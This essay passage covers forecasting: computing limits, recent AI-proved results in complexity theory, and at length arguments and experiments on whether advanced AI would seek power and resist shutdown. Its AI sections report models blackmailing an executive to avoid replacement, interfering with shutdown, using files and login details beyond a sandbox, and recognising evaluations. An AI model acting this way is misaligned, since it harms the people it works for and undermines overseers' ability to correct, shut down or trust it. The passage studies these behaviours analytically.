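Predictions about an interstellar probe's machinery are less certain than predictions about its speed. A probe near another star can't wait years for instructions from home, so it has to make its own decisions. Hein and Baxter (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, use exploratory engineering to compare designs for such probes. They estimate that a craft with as much computing power as a human brain would weigh dozens to hundreds of tonnes if launched between 2050 and 2060. At 100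 tonnes and a tenth of light speed, its kinetic energy would equal about a month of humanity's present energy use. Hein and Baxter assume that computing power will keep growing at its recent rate, so their mass estimate is a forecast of progress by those dates rather than a lower bound on mass. They name two neglected problems: protecting the computer from radiation, and the role of AI in getting a probe to copy itself.

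Claim C still deserves high confidence. It would be false only if no machine, however skilled its makers, could keep working for a century or so between stars and then build another. Voyager 1 was still sending data more than 45 years after its launch, and living things have been repairing and copying themselves for billions of years. Nobody has built a machine that can repair and copy itself as living things do, but no known law of nature forbids one. Whether a civilisation would choose to make the journey is a separate question.

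### How much computing a star could power

A well-known upper bound on computing comes from heat. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information, the smallest unit a computer stores, releases at least

k × T × ln 2

of energy as heat, where T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero) and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. At a room temperature of 300 kelvins this comes to about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. The Sun gives out about 3.8 × 10^26 joules a second. Dividing the second figure by the first gives about 1.3 × 10^47 erasures a second.

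A civilisation could exceed that number with one star by running its computer at a lower temperature, since the energy needed to erase a bit falls in proportion. A computer ten times colder gets ten times as many erasures from the same energy, but because cold surfaces shed heat very slowly, the shell that radiates its heat into space has to be about 100 times as wide.

| Temperature | Erasures per second on the Sun's output | Radius of a shell that could radiate the heat |
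| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 K | 1.3 × 10^47 | 1.7 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun |
| 30 K | 1.3 × 10^48 | 170 times that distance |
| 3 K | 1.3 × 10^49 | about half a light year |

The last shell is larger than the pattern suggests because space is at about 2.7 kelvins, so a surface at 3 kelvins absorbs about two-thirds as much heat as it emits.

Another way round the figure is to avoid erasing bits. An ordinary AND gate, a basic part of a computer, takes in two bits and puts out one. An output of 0 could have come from any of three inputs, so the gate has lost information. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can carry out any calculation reversibly. It records each step as it works out the answer, copies the answer, and then runs backwards to clear the record without erasing anything.

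Reversible computing can, in principle, make the energy wasted in each step as small as the designer likes. But it takes extra memory and time, the steps have to be slow to waste little energy, and correcting errors still means erasing bits. Nobody knows how far an advanced civilisation could take the method. Landauer's principle therefore limits a room-temperature computer running on one star's power to erasing about 10^47 bits per second, but it doesn't set the same limit on the total amount of computing, which could be far larger.

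### Limits that people proved and limits they only believed

A mathematical proof can give a firmer limit than physics can, because no later experiment will overturn it. But experts also rely on limits that nobody has proved. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems at OpenAI showed that several of these supposed limits were wrong.

One concerned multiplying square matrices, which are tables of numbers with n rows and n columns. The obvious method takes about n^3 steps. Volker Strassen found one in 1969 that takes about n^2.81, and by 2024 other researchers had brought the exponent down to about 2.371, according to Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. The exponent can't go below 2, because the answer has n^2 entries. Many researchers expected the true value to be 2.

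Computer scientists who believed that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 2 had little evidence for it. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) attributed opinions on the question to "a sense of how the world should be". In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls often hearing colleagues express "extreme confidence" in 2. He was sceptical because he saw no strong argument for 2, though he had none for a higher number either.

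The true exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. OpenAI's October proof showed that methods can get arbitrarily close to 9/4, and its November proof showed that none can get below it. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) proved the October result again by constructing such methods explicitly. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an independent rebuild of the November proof, which passed two separate checking programs. For matrices with a million rows, n^(9/4) is about 32 times n^2, ignoring constant factors. A forecaster who assumed that a sufficiently advanced civilisation would reach n^2 would have predicted something impossible.

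Other researchers had also shown that the kind of argument OpenAI used in October could not get below 9/4. Maier notes that this barrier applied to one method and did not rule out a better result by another. It resembles the fuel problem of chemical rockets. In this case 9/4 turned out to be the true limit, but only the November proof established that.

Experts made the opposite mistake about multiplying whole numbers and thought a limit was tighter than it is. For millennia, mathematicians believed that the method taught in schools, which takes about n^2 steps for numbers with n digits, was the fastest. A 23-year-old student proved them wrong in 1960, as Murtagh (2026) recounts in *Mathematicians still don't know the fastest way to multiply numbers*. By 2021 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven had a method that takes about n log n steps, and most experts thought that nobody could do better.

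OpenAI's new algorithm for multiplying integers takes about n × (log n)^(1−ε) steps, where ε is a tiny positive number. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes n log n as a barrier that had stood since the 1960s. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, Harvey (2026) gives the first value of ε as 2^−182, so small that the saving would be undetectable for any number that could fit in the visible universe. Harvey nevertheless calls it an enormous improvement by the standards of the subject, because previous records had improved on one another by much less. Whether a broken limit matters depends on the decision at hand. Here an expert belief failed completely, but someone estimating what an advanced computer could do would hardly need to change a figure.

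A proved limit can also apply more narrowly than it seems to. The standard method for computing the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, takes about N log N steps for N samples. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) reports that earlier proofs that this could not be improved all relied on restrictions on the calculation. Jacques Morgenstern's 1973 proof, for example, assumed that the calculation never multiplies by a constant larger than 1 in magnitude. OpenAI proved in November that without such restrictions the minimum in the standard model is about N × √(log N). For a million samples, that could reduce the number of steps by a factor of four or five at most. Morgenstern's proof was sound, but it did not cover every possible method, just as Landauer's principle does not cover computers that avoid erasing bits.

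When a belief of this kind fails, claims that depend on it may fail too. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a conjecture that certain logical puzzles take exponentially long to solve in the worst case. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science* (Popular AI, 2026) describes OpenAI's announcement in October that its AI had disproved the conjecture, and notes that many claims about which problems are too hard to solve quickly rest on the conjecture. Without it, those claims may still be true, but they need other support.

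Wide expert belief in a conjecture is still decent evidence that it is true, though it doesn't justify the near-certainty that a proof does. Harvey remarks that most of the other astonishing results in OpenAI's October release "were at least supposed to be true". In an example from Aaronson, researchers had hardly doubted that random choices give no extra power to programs that use very little memory, and they were right.

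### Clarke's two failures

The novelist Arthur C. Clarke's *Profiles of the Future* (1962) sorts mistaken claims of impossibility into failures of nerve and failures of imagination. In a failure of nerve, someone has all the relevant facts but won't accept what follows from them. In a failure of imagination, the decisive facts are still unknown, and someone assumes there are none to find.

One of Clarke's examples of a failure of nerve is the chemist Alexander Bickerton, who in 1926 dismissed the idea of shooting something to the Moon. Bickerton calculated that a gram of nitroglycerine contains only about a tenth of the energy needed to lift a gram away from the Earth, so the explosive could not even lift itself. His arithmetic was correct, but most of the fuel doesn't have to escape the Earth, because a rocket burns it on the way and leaves the exhaust behind, as Tsiolkovsky's equation had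 already shown.

Clarke cites the philosopher Auguste Comte as an example of a failure of imagination. Comte wrote in 1835 that people would never learn what the stars are made of. Within about 25 years, chemists found that each element leaves its own pattern of lines in a spectrum of light, which let them identify elements in the Sun. Experts who took n log n as the limit for multiplication made a similar mistake.

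Other people can catch a failure of nerve at the time by redoing the calculation, and they can answer anyone who rejects claim C because starships sound like fiction in the same way. A failure of imagination is much harder to catch, because nobody yet knows the missing fact. The best protection is to ask what a claimed limit is based on. The ban on perpetual motion is based on a law that physicists have tested in many ways, whereas Comte claimed his limit because he could not think of a method.

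Clarke's collection is biased because he was looking for claims of impossibility that had failed. Others, such as those about perpetual motion, have held up. Luke Muehlhauser, who read widely in old predictions, gives his impression in *Futurism's Track Record* that educated opinion has almost always greatly underestimated what would become feasible, and that futurists were much better at predicting feasibility than dates or social effects.

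### From possible to done

Edge's *Drexler's Law* states Drexler's First Law, that "Physical technology evolves toward limits set by physical law." The law goes beyond exploratory engineering because it predicts what people will do. It may hold in the very long run, but it allows for long pauses and reversals. People walked on the Moon between 1969 and 1972, and nobody went back to its surface for the next fifty years. Concorde carried passengers faster than sound from 1976 to 2003, and no airliner has done so since. In both cases the technology worked, but too few people wanted to pay for it.

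The economist Robin Hanson makes this his main criticism in *My Critique Of Drexler*, on Overcoming Bias. He accepts that physics allows atomically precise manufacturing, and expects little in *Nanosystems* to be very wrong. But he points out that Drexler's physics is compatible with technology growing at its present rate for a few more centuries, or at a tenth of that rate for millennia. Yet Drexler wrote as if the change would come suddenly, and perhaps soon. Hanson guessed that 27 years had brought the world 10 to 30 per cent of the way, which left one to three centuries to go. One reader replied that this estimate assumes human researchers, and that machine intelligence could greatly speed up the work. That may be right, but the date would then depend on a forecast about AI, which can't be derived from the physics of manufacturing.

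Drexler also expected that people with such machines would feel they had enough and have little reason to fight over resources. Hanson replies that economists have mostly given up the idea that people stop wanting more once they are rich. Drexler's prediction was about what the machines' owners would want, but his safety margins covered only what the machines could do.

What is possible is a better guide to what will be done when a being pushes every ability to its limit. Olson (2017), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, argues that the spread of such a being through the universe would be easier to model than the migrations of early hominids on Earth, because matter is spread evenly over very large distances and an expander that always takes the nearest unclaimed galaxy behaves simply. Olson tested this on a simulated map of 44,215 galaxies, with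 no single journey longer than 60 million light years. On average, the shortest route to a galaxy was only 1.1 per cent longer than a straight line, so a smoothly growing sphere is a good approximation of the expansion.

We can therefore infer a lot from Olson's model about where such an expander would be after a billion years. But Olson assumes that the expander wants as much of the universe as it can get, and nothing in the physics shows that any advanced mind would want that.

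## Forecasting what an artificial mind would want and do

Claim B is that a machine far cleverer than people would seek resources and resist being switched off. This claim concerns what the machine would do with its abilities, so physics cannot settle it. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes three ways to predict such a machine's behaviour before anyone has built it.

One way to predict what an artificial mind will do is to look at its design. If the designers can give the machine a lasting goal they chose, a forecaster who knows that goal can predict that the machine will pursue it. But the designers may reward the wrong thing. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes a program that earned rewards when few dry tomatoes were in view. It learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. Designers can also choose a sensible reward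 and still get the wrong goal, because two goals may produce the same behaviour during training. Another program learned to open chests with keys, but in a place with plenty of keys it collected the keys and ignored the chests.

Another way to predict what an artificial mind would want is to start from a particular person. If engineers copied that person's brain in software, the copy might have the same motives. The copy would have to be very faithful, and the motives would have to survive any later changes that made it cleverer. Bostrom warns that either the copying or the later changes could corrupt them. Nobody has copied a human brain like this. Today's language models learn from human writing, which ties them much more loosely to human motives.

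The third and last approach is to ask what the machine would have reason to do whatever its final goal. Bostrom calls these convergent instrumental reasons. A forecaster who uses them doesn't need to know the goal, but the machine must have goals and be good at choosing means to them. The forecast fails if the means have more drawbacks than benefits for the machine, or if its goal is one of the exceptions. Even when the forecast succeeds, the forecaster can predict only what the machine will try to gain, not which actions it will take, which is Vingean uncertainty again. Claim B depends on this approach.

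### Many goals, similar means

Bostrom's argument combines two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that, in principle, more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A highly intelligent machine could therefore want only to count the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom thinks a machine could be less like us than an alien would be, since evolution would have shaped the alien's motives. He allows a few exceptions, such as a mind that urgently wants to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

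Some people object that a clever enough mind would discover what is right and then do it. Bostrom's answer relies on his narrow definition of intelligence. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on future Tuesdays. The man may be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner. A machine could likewise lack whatever makes moral truths motivating and still plan better than anyone. This is a good defence of the thesis as a claim about which minds are possible, but it does not show that strange goals are likely.

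Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain things would raise an agent's chance of achieving its goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He names five: survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology, and more resources.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had published a similar list in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He expected advanced AI systems to improve themselves, become more rational, preserve their goals, avoid fooling themselves about whether they had achieved those goals, protect themselves, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. By drives he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom finds the word misleading because it suggests an urge. Nobody would say that people have a drive to file tax returns, for example,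 since most do it to avoid trouble.

Each item on Bostrom's list has exceptions. Software that can copy itself may not care whether any one copy survives. An agent might change its own goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. The young sea squirt swims until it finds a rock to settle on, then digests part of its brain, which it no longer needs. If rivals have already taken the available resources, an agent may gain nothing by looking for more.

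The thesis is weakest where it infers that agents are likely to pursue something because it would be useful to them. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow says that a billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to get it, because trying would take time and might fail. Thorstad adds that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, since he also cares about other people and the law. Thorstad separates three claims: that power would be useful for most goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity. Arguments for catastrophe, such as Joe Carlsmith's chain of six premises, depend on the third. Claim B depends only on the second, so it could be true even if the machine never took over.

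### When taking resources pays

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, tried to turn these ideas into mathematics. They divide the universe into regions. An agent spends resources on actions in each region, and some actions yield more resources than they use. The agent's total score is the sum of its scores for the final state of every region:

U = U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ.

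An agent is indifferent to a region if its score there is the same whatever happens. Suppose people live in such a region, and the region's resources would let the agent score higher elsewhere than it could without them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every best plan then includes taking resources from the region.

The result extends to an agent that cares a little about the region. If the agent's score there can vary by at most 5 points, and the region's resources would add 8 points elsewhere, every best plan still takes resources from the region. If the resources would add only 3 points, the theorem doesn't determine whether the best plans take them.

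In the main example, each region is a row of 0s and 1s, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can destroy a digit to gain a unit of energy, or spend a unit to change a 0 into a 1. If it is indifferent to a region, it destroys all the digits there, or all but one, provided there are enough 0s to change elsewhere. If it cares about the region, it leaves at most one 0. Both outcomes would be bad for inhabitants who valued their mixture of 0s and 1s.

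The model also helps to assess some reassuring arguments. Frank Tipler has claimed that resources are so abundant that powerful machines would leave people alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that a machine could use Earth's resources as well as those in space. It would leave Earth alone only if collecting Earth's resources used up more resources than it gained. Others have argued that machines would trade with people rather than rob them. In the model, this is true only while trade brings in more than force does.

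These results follow almost directly from the assumptions, as the paper itself states. The agent always finds the best possible plan, which no real machine could do, and its goal is given from the start. The agent is also separate from the world it acts on, so the model cannot naturally represent someone switching the agent off. The theorems therefore support the first half of claim B, about resources, better than the second.

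### Why staying on serves most goals

Suppose an agent can either let people switch it off, which leads to a final state called Off, or stay on and then choose one of three final states, A, B or C. Its goal ranks the four states from best to worst without ties, and we know nothing about the ranking. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible rankings, and Off comes top in 6 of them. In the other 18, or three-quarters, the agent does better by staying on. This is true even if it doesn't value its own survival, because the state it wants most is usually one it can't reach from Off.

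Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They consider agents whose goals assign a reward to each state of the world. Take any such goal and shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way. In certain environments, at least half of the shuffled goals favour the choice that keeps more options open. Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a state s as

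power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)].

Here R(s) is the reward for being in s, and V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from s onwards. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones. The average covers all the goals the agent might have. Power in this sense is the agent's ability to do well at whatever goal it turns out to have.

Turner and Prasad Tadepalli strengthened the result in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). In a small environment with a shutdown state, at least three-quarters of the shuffled goals favour avoiding shutdown, the same share as in the tree above. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that in the video game Pac-Man, perhaps one goal in a million would make dying immediately the best choice.

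Thorstad objects that these shares depend on how we count states. Suppose engineers replace Off with what he calls Dreamland, a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, from which the agent can never return. If Dreamland has nine states and the original A, B and C remain, the agent's favourite state is in Dreamland in three-quarters of the possible rankings.

| States after switching off | States reachable by staying on | Share of rankings that favour staying on |
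| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 75% |
| 1 | 99 | 99% |
| 9 | 3 | 25% |

If the counting is reliable, a big enough Dreamland would solve the problem. If that conclusion seems absurd, because a sensible machine would see nine ways of counting sheep as much the same, then the counting was never a good guide. This is a strong objection to the percentages, but a weaker one to the simpler point that a machine with a job to finish can't finish it in Off or in Dreamland, however many states either contains.

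The theorems also establish little about resources. Turner and colleagues conjecture that the agents they study would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but Thorstad notes that they offer no extended argument for this. An agent that keeps its options open might even want people around, since people increase the number of things it can do.

### Goals drawn at random

Gallow reaches a more sceptical result with a different model. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are unknown to us. Every possible history of the world gets a score for how well it satisfies Sia. He assumes that each history has the same expected score, that scores equally far above and below it are equally likely, and that learning one history's score reveals nothing about the others. Gallow proves that, under these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two courses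 of action.

Some biases appear when there are more than two options or when choices come in sequence. Sia will tend to favour acts that leave less to chance. With normally distributed scores, the spread of an act's possible value to Sia is proportional to

√(p₁² + p₂² + …),

where the p's are the probabilities of the histories it might lead to. An act with one certain result has a spread of 1, and a coin toss between two results has a spread of about 0.71. The act with the wider spread is more likely to be the best of several options, and also more likely to be the worst.

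Sia will also tend to keep its present desires, at least in simple cases, because a Sia with new desires would make choices that the present Sia might not like. It will also tend to choose acts that allow more choices later. Suppose it can take only one of ten prizes, which are offered one a day, and each is equally likely to be its favourite. The chance that the first is its favourite is one in ten, so it will probably wait.

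Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, technology or resources. Keeping more choices open does not always make an agent safer. In one example, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Roulette leads to more possible choices, so Sia will often prefer it. Gallow also points out that one action can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. People asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't pick either.

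A reader of an earlier draft of Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* objected that its models contain no actions like improving technology or gaining resources. The reader proposed a world described by 1,000 numbers, which an agent can adjust over a million steps. Each step normally changes a number by 0.01, but if the agent spends its first step on better technology, each later step can change a number by 0.1. The reader expected the improvement to be worth the lost step for the vast majority of goals. Gallow answered that he was not at all confident what would happen, because the bias towards having more choices later and the bias against leaving things to chance might work against each other.

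The reader then objected that Gallow's proof compares complete plans, while the question is which first step Sia is likely to take. In the prize example, any two prizes are equally likely to be the favourite, yet nine of the ten plans begin with waiting. So the equal chances in his proof are compatible with strong convergence on a first step. The reader is right, but this doesn't show how often real choices resemble the proposed model, where the improvement is easy to obtain and helps with almost everything. A machine that could get more computing power only by deceiving its operators would face a very different choice from one that could get it by asking.

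### How much is enough

On the most natural account, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that this only makes sense as a comparison with some other action. Almost any agent has a reason to gather extreme amounts of resources rather than none. But that is only dangerous if there is no option in between, and people could make sure that machines have easy access to moderate amounts.

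Sharadin rejects the worrying claim that almost any agent has a reason to gather extreme rather than moderate amounts of resources. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now, for example, is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million.

Bostrom had anticipated goals like this with the example of a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check the count again and again. Each check adds less than the one before, but if checking has no downside and the machine has nothing better to do, it never has a reason to stop. The gum buyer has a deadline, which leaves no time for endless checks. A small downside to checking would also stop the paperclip machine, because the gain from another check soon becomes tiny. So a limited goal gives a machine little reason to gather resources without end, unless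 gathering them has almost no downside. Sharadin does not show that an advanced machine's goals would be limited.

### What more power means

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to defend what is right in the convergence thesis. His agents face finite decision trees in which some steps depend on chance. Each agent tries to maximise its expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Tarsney doesn't assume in advance that an agent's goal favours any outcome over another, and he rules out no goal, but he does assume that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes.

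Tarsney defines an agent's power in a given position as the range of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. He compares four definitions of having more power.

| The stronger position offers | An agent with a random goal will choose it |
| --- | --- |
| Every lottery the weaker one offers, and some others | More often than not |
| Every lottery the weaker one offers, with room to improve on each in any direction | Almost certainly |
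| The same as the first row, but only after relabelling the outcomes | At least half the time |
| The same as the second row, but only after relabelling the outcomes | More often than not |

The first definition covers survival fairly well, because a surviving agent can usually choose to do nothing, as a destroyed agent must, but also has other options. The second roughly fits money or energy when they would help with any goal. Real choices rarely match either definition exactly, because gaining one option usually means giving up another.

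Tarsney also proves that no definition can rank every pair of positions and still predict what random agents will choose. For example, an agent might choose between two positions, each with ten possible outcomes. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome and then gets each of the other nine with equal probability. In the second, it can give any one outcome a probability of 3/12, leaving 1/12 for each of the rest. An agent that dislikes one outcome and is happy with the rest prefers the first position, where it is certain to be happy, to the second, where the probability is 11/12. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, where its chance of getting that outcome is 1/4 instead of 1/9. We can't tell which position a random agent will choose without knowing more about how its goal arose.

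The prediction gets stronger as the available power approaches the ability to bring about any outcome at will. Almost any agent of this kind would find such power attractive, unless the risks were high or it already expected to do very well. Tarsney thinks we may learn little from convergence in a world with many rivals, where seeking power is risky and nobody can come close to controlling everything. So claim B depends partly on the machine's circumstances. Tarsney is unsure how much weight to give the wider argument for catastrophe, and he leaves open what would happen if a machine disliked seeking power in itself.

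### From possible goals to trained ones

The formal results about random goals have the same gap as the comparison with a lottery, because training doesn't give every possible goal an equal chance. Another reader of Gallow's draft said that the only non-arbitrary way to weight possible goals is by how often actual training produces them.

Thorstad illustrates the gap with a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. If we swap the values he puts on the two outcomes, he becomes a robber. If we add blackmail and murder to the list, most ways of reassigning his values among the options would make him prefer some crime. But a longer list of possible crimes doesn't make him more likely to commit one, because his upbringing didn't assign his values at random. Similarly, a machine might avoid harmful goals because its training was good at excluding them, however many such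 goals are possible.

The main dispute is over how good training has to be. Thorstad grants that a machine might end up with slightly wrong goals, such as caring a little too much about whether people drink green tea. A catastrophe would require an error so large that the machine was willing to let humanity lose control in pursuit of its goals. He thinks language models are less prone to crude errors because they understand what people mean. When he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to experiment on in order to cure cancer quickly, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence that the model could recognise the right answer, but weak evidence about what a more capable machine would do if causing harm would advance its goals.

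Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar argue in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) that training leaves much of the problem in place. They consider all the goals that would have earned an agent the same rewards in training, though these goals may lead it to act differently in a new situation. They prove that, under some simplifying assumptions, an agent with one of these goals is likely to avoid shutdown when it first gets the chance. This result is more relevant to trained machines than a proof about all possible goals. But it still requires an assumption about which of these goals the machine learns, and training may strongly favour some of them for reasons that the model leaves out.

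So the mathematics gives a reason for concern, but researchers can only find out how often trained machines behave as claim B predicts by testing them.

### Tests of present models

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere put 16 leading language models in charge of email at fictional companies. In one scenario, the emails revealed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96 of 100 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave few other ways of avoiding replacement, so these figures don't estimate how often models would do this in ordinary work.

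In one variation of the test, many models still resorted to blackmail when they were told that their replacement would have the same goal. Convergence doesn't explain this well, because the replacement would have kept pursuing the goal. The models may have been imitating stories about threatened machines, or may have valued their own continuation. Direct instructions not to behave this way reduced the rate but did not eliminate the behaviour.

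In a simpler experiment on shutdown alone, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research gave models a series of easy problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down before they had finished (*Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, 2025). Some models interfered with the shutdown so that they could continue, in up to 97 per cent of runs depending on the model and the wording of the prompt. Some did so even when explicitly told not to.

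Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that models interfered with shutdown because they were confused about which instruction took priority. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), they report that the models they tested stopped interfering once the instructions stated clearly that allowing shutdown mattered more than finishing the task. A hidden wish to survive is therefore a poor explanation of those results. But the results fit the convergence thesis quite well, since the models had treated shutdown as an obstacle to their task. They also fit Omohundro's definition of a drive as a tendency that is present unless something counteracts it, as the clearer instructions did here.

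Other tests check whether models stay within the limits of a task. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) reports how Anthropic's models behaved in a sandbox (an isolated space meant to keep a program away from other systems) that testers had deliberately weakened. Claude Mythos 5 used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.1 per cent for the later Mythos 5.2 and 3.3 per cent for Opus 5.5, another recent model.

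The rate of overstepping limits fell from 39 per cent in Anthropic's older model to 3.1 per cent in the newer one, even though the newer model was better at finding software bugs. This is evidence against the idea that more capable models must overstep their limits more often.

The lower figure might also mean that the newer model was better at recognising a test. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Only about 4 per cent of such cases would therefore show what the model does when that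 possibility doesn't come up.

A model can behave very differently when it thinks a situation is real than when it thinks it is being tested. When Lynch and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 to consider which was the case, it resorted to blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5 per cent of those where it said it was being tested. We can't use this ratio to correct the 3.1 per cent, because Opus 4 is an older model and the test was different. A model may also behave well in both situations, and it may consider that something might be a test without believing it. We therefore don't know whether the true figure for real use is higher, or by how much.

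### From present models to much cleverer ones

Tests can establish that a behaviour occurs. Before 2025, it was reasonable to doubt that ordinary training would ever produce a machine that interfered with its own shutdown, and the Palisade experiment removed that doubt. Tests can also show which changes in training or instructions make the behaviour rarer.

Tests are much worse at showing that a behaviour will not happen than at showing that it can. If a model passes 1,000 independent tests with no failures, we can be about 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below 0.3 per cent, because 0.997^1000 is about 0.05. Even a rate of 0.1 per cent would mean 1,000 failures in a million uses. The calculation is valid only if the tests resemble real use and the model behaves the same way in both.

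A superintelligence's behaviour in tests may not predict its behaviour outside them. It would probably be better than today's systems at telling tests from reality, and it would have options that nobody can safely offer in a test, perhaps including the near-absolute power that Tarsney's agents find most attractive. Bostrom describes a machine that wants only to calculate the digits of pi and cooperates with people for as long as that yields the most digits. Its good record would not show what it would do once it could calculate more digits without them. A machine that cared about people would have the same record, so we would need some way to examine a machine's goals other than watching its behaviour.

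Poor results from present models aren't a reliable guide to more capable ones either. Some of the failures in 2025 came from unclear instructions, which a cleverer machine might understand correctly. Developers may also find training methods that work better on more capable systems. The drop between the two Mythos models is compatible with this.

### How far claim B holds

Claim B is too strong as people usually state it. It would be true of nearly every superintelligence only if nearly all of them had the right sort of goal, and neither the theorems nor the tests establish that. A narrower version deserves a good deal of confidence. A machine will probably seek resources and resist shutdown if it consistently pursues a goal with no natural stopping point, can gain resources easily, and puts little value on what it would disturb. Much of this follows from what it means to pursue a goal well.

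Even a modest goal can give a machine a reason to stay on until it has finished, as the shutdown experiment suggests. Gathering resources on a large scale requires a more open-ended goal, or resources so easy to get that even a tiny gain is worth having. A forecaster should therefore be more confident that an unfinished task will create some pressure against shutdown than that a machine will try to take everything it can. Developers can counteract either tendency, but nobody can yet show that their methods would keep working on a machine much cleverer than the people testing it.

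## Forecasting alien civilisations from the one example we have

We can test the claim that a civilisation a million years older than ours would be peaceful only against the history of life on Earth and the fact that astronomers have not detected another civilisation.

One example shows that civilisations are possible, but not how common they are. Anyone who asks how often they arise must live on a planet where one did, even if such planets are extremely rare. We also can't tell from one example which of its features are accidents. In *Ten Thousand Revolutions* (2006), the anthropologist Kathryn Denning, who studies how SETI scientists use human history, recalls that in 1698 the astronomer Christiaan Huygens took dark spots on Jupiter for clouds of water. He inferred rain, then plants, then animals, and finally reasoning creatures with houses, wars, geometry and astronomical instruments.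 Huygens admitted that his argument would fail if he was wrong about the planets, but he didn't worry about his assumptions about society.

### Whether survivors must be peaceful

The usual argument for claim A is based on survival. Sagan (1994), in *Pale Blue Dot*, imagined many planets whose inhabitants discover science and gain the power to destroy themselves. Some set limits on its use and come through, while others perish. As an argument for peaceful aliens, this becomes:

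1. Advanced technology gives a civilisation the means to destroy itself.
2. A violent civilisation with those means will sooner or later use them on itself.
3. So a civilisation that has had them for a million years is not violent.
4. So it would not use force against weaker strangers.

The first two steps are somewhat persuasive. If a civilisation has a one in 10,000 risk of destroying itself each year, its chance of lasting a million years is (1 − 0.0001)^1,000,000, or about 4 × 10^−44. If the yearly risk is one in a million, the chance is 37 per cent. So a civilisation that has survived that long has almost certainly kept the risk very low.

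It may have done so without being gentle, though. A single government that crushes all opposition might also prevent a final war, and so might spreading into colonies too far apart to destroy one another. Step 4 has a bigger gap, because war between equals can ruin both sides, but attacking someone who can't hit back carries little risk. The Roman Empire kept most of its interior at peace for about two centuries while still fighting wars of conquest beyond its borders. A civilisation must avoid endangering itself to survive, but cruelty to the helpless may not endanger it.

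Baum and colleagues give a version of the argument that does cover strangers. They suggest that refusing to cooperate is risky, so civilisations that refuse may tend to die out early. This argument would hold if civilisations often met others strong enough to punish them. If such meetings are rare, an aggressive civilisation could last a million years without ever attacking someone stronger. They also point out that aliens may be as divided as humans are, in which case we would be safe only if every faction able to reach Earth were peaceful.

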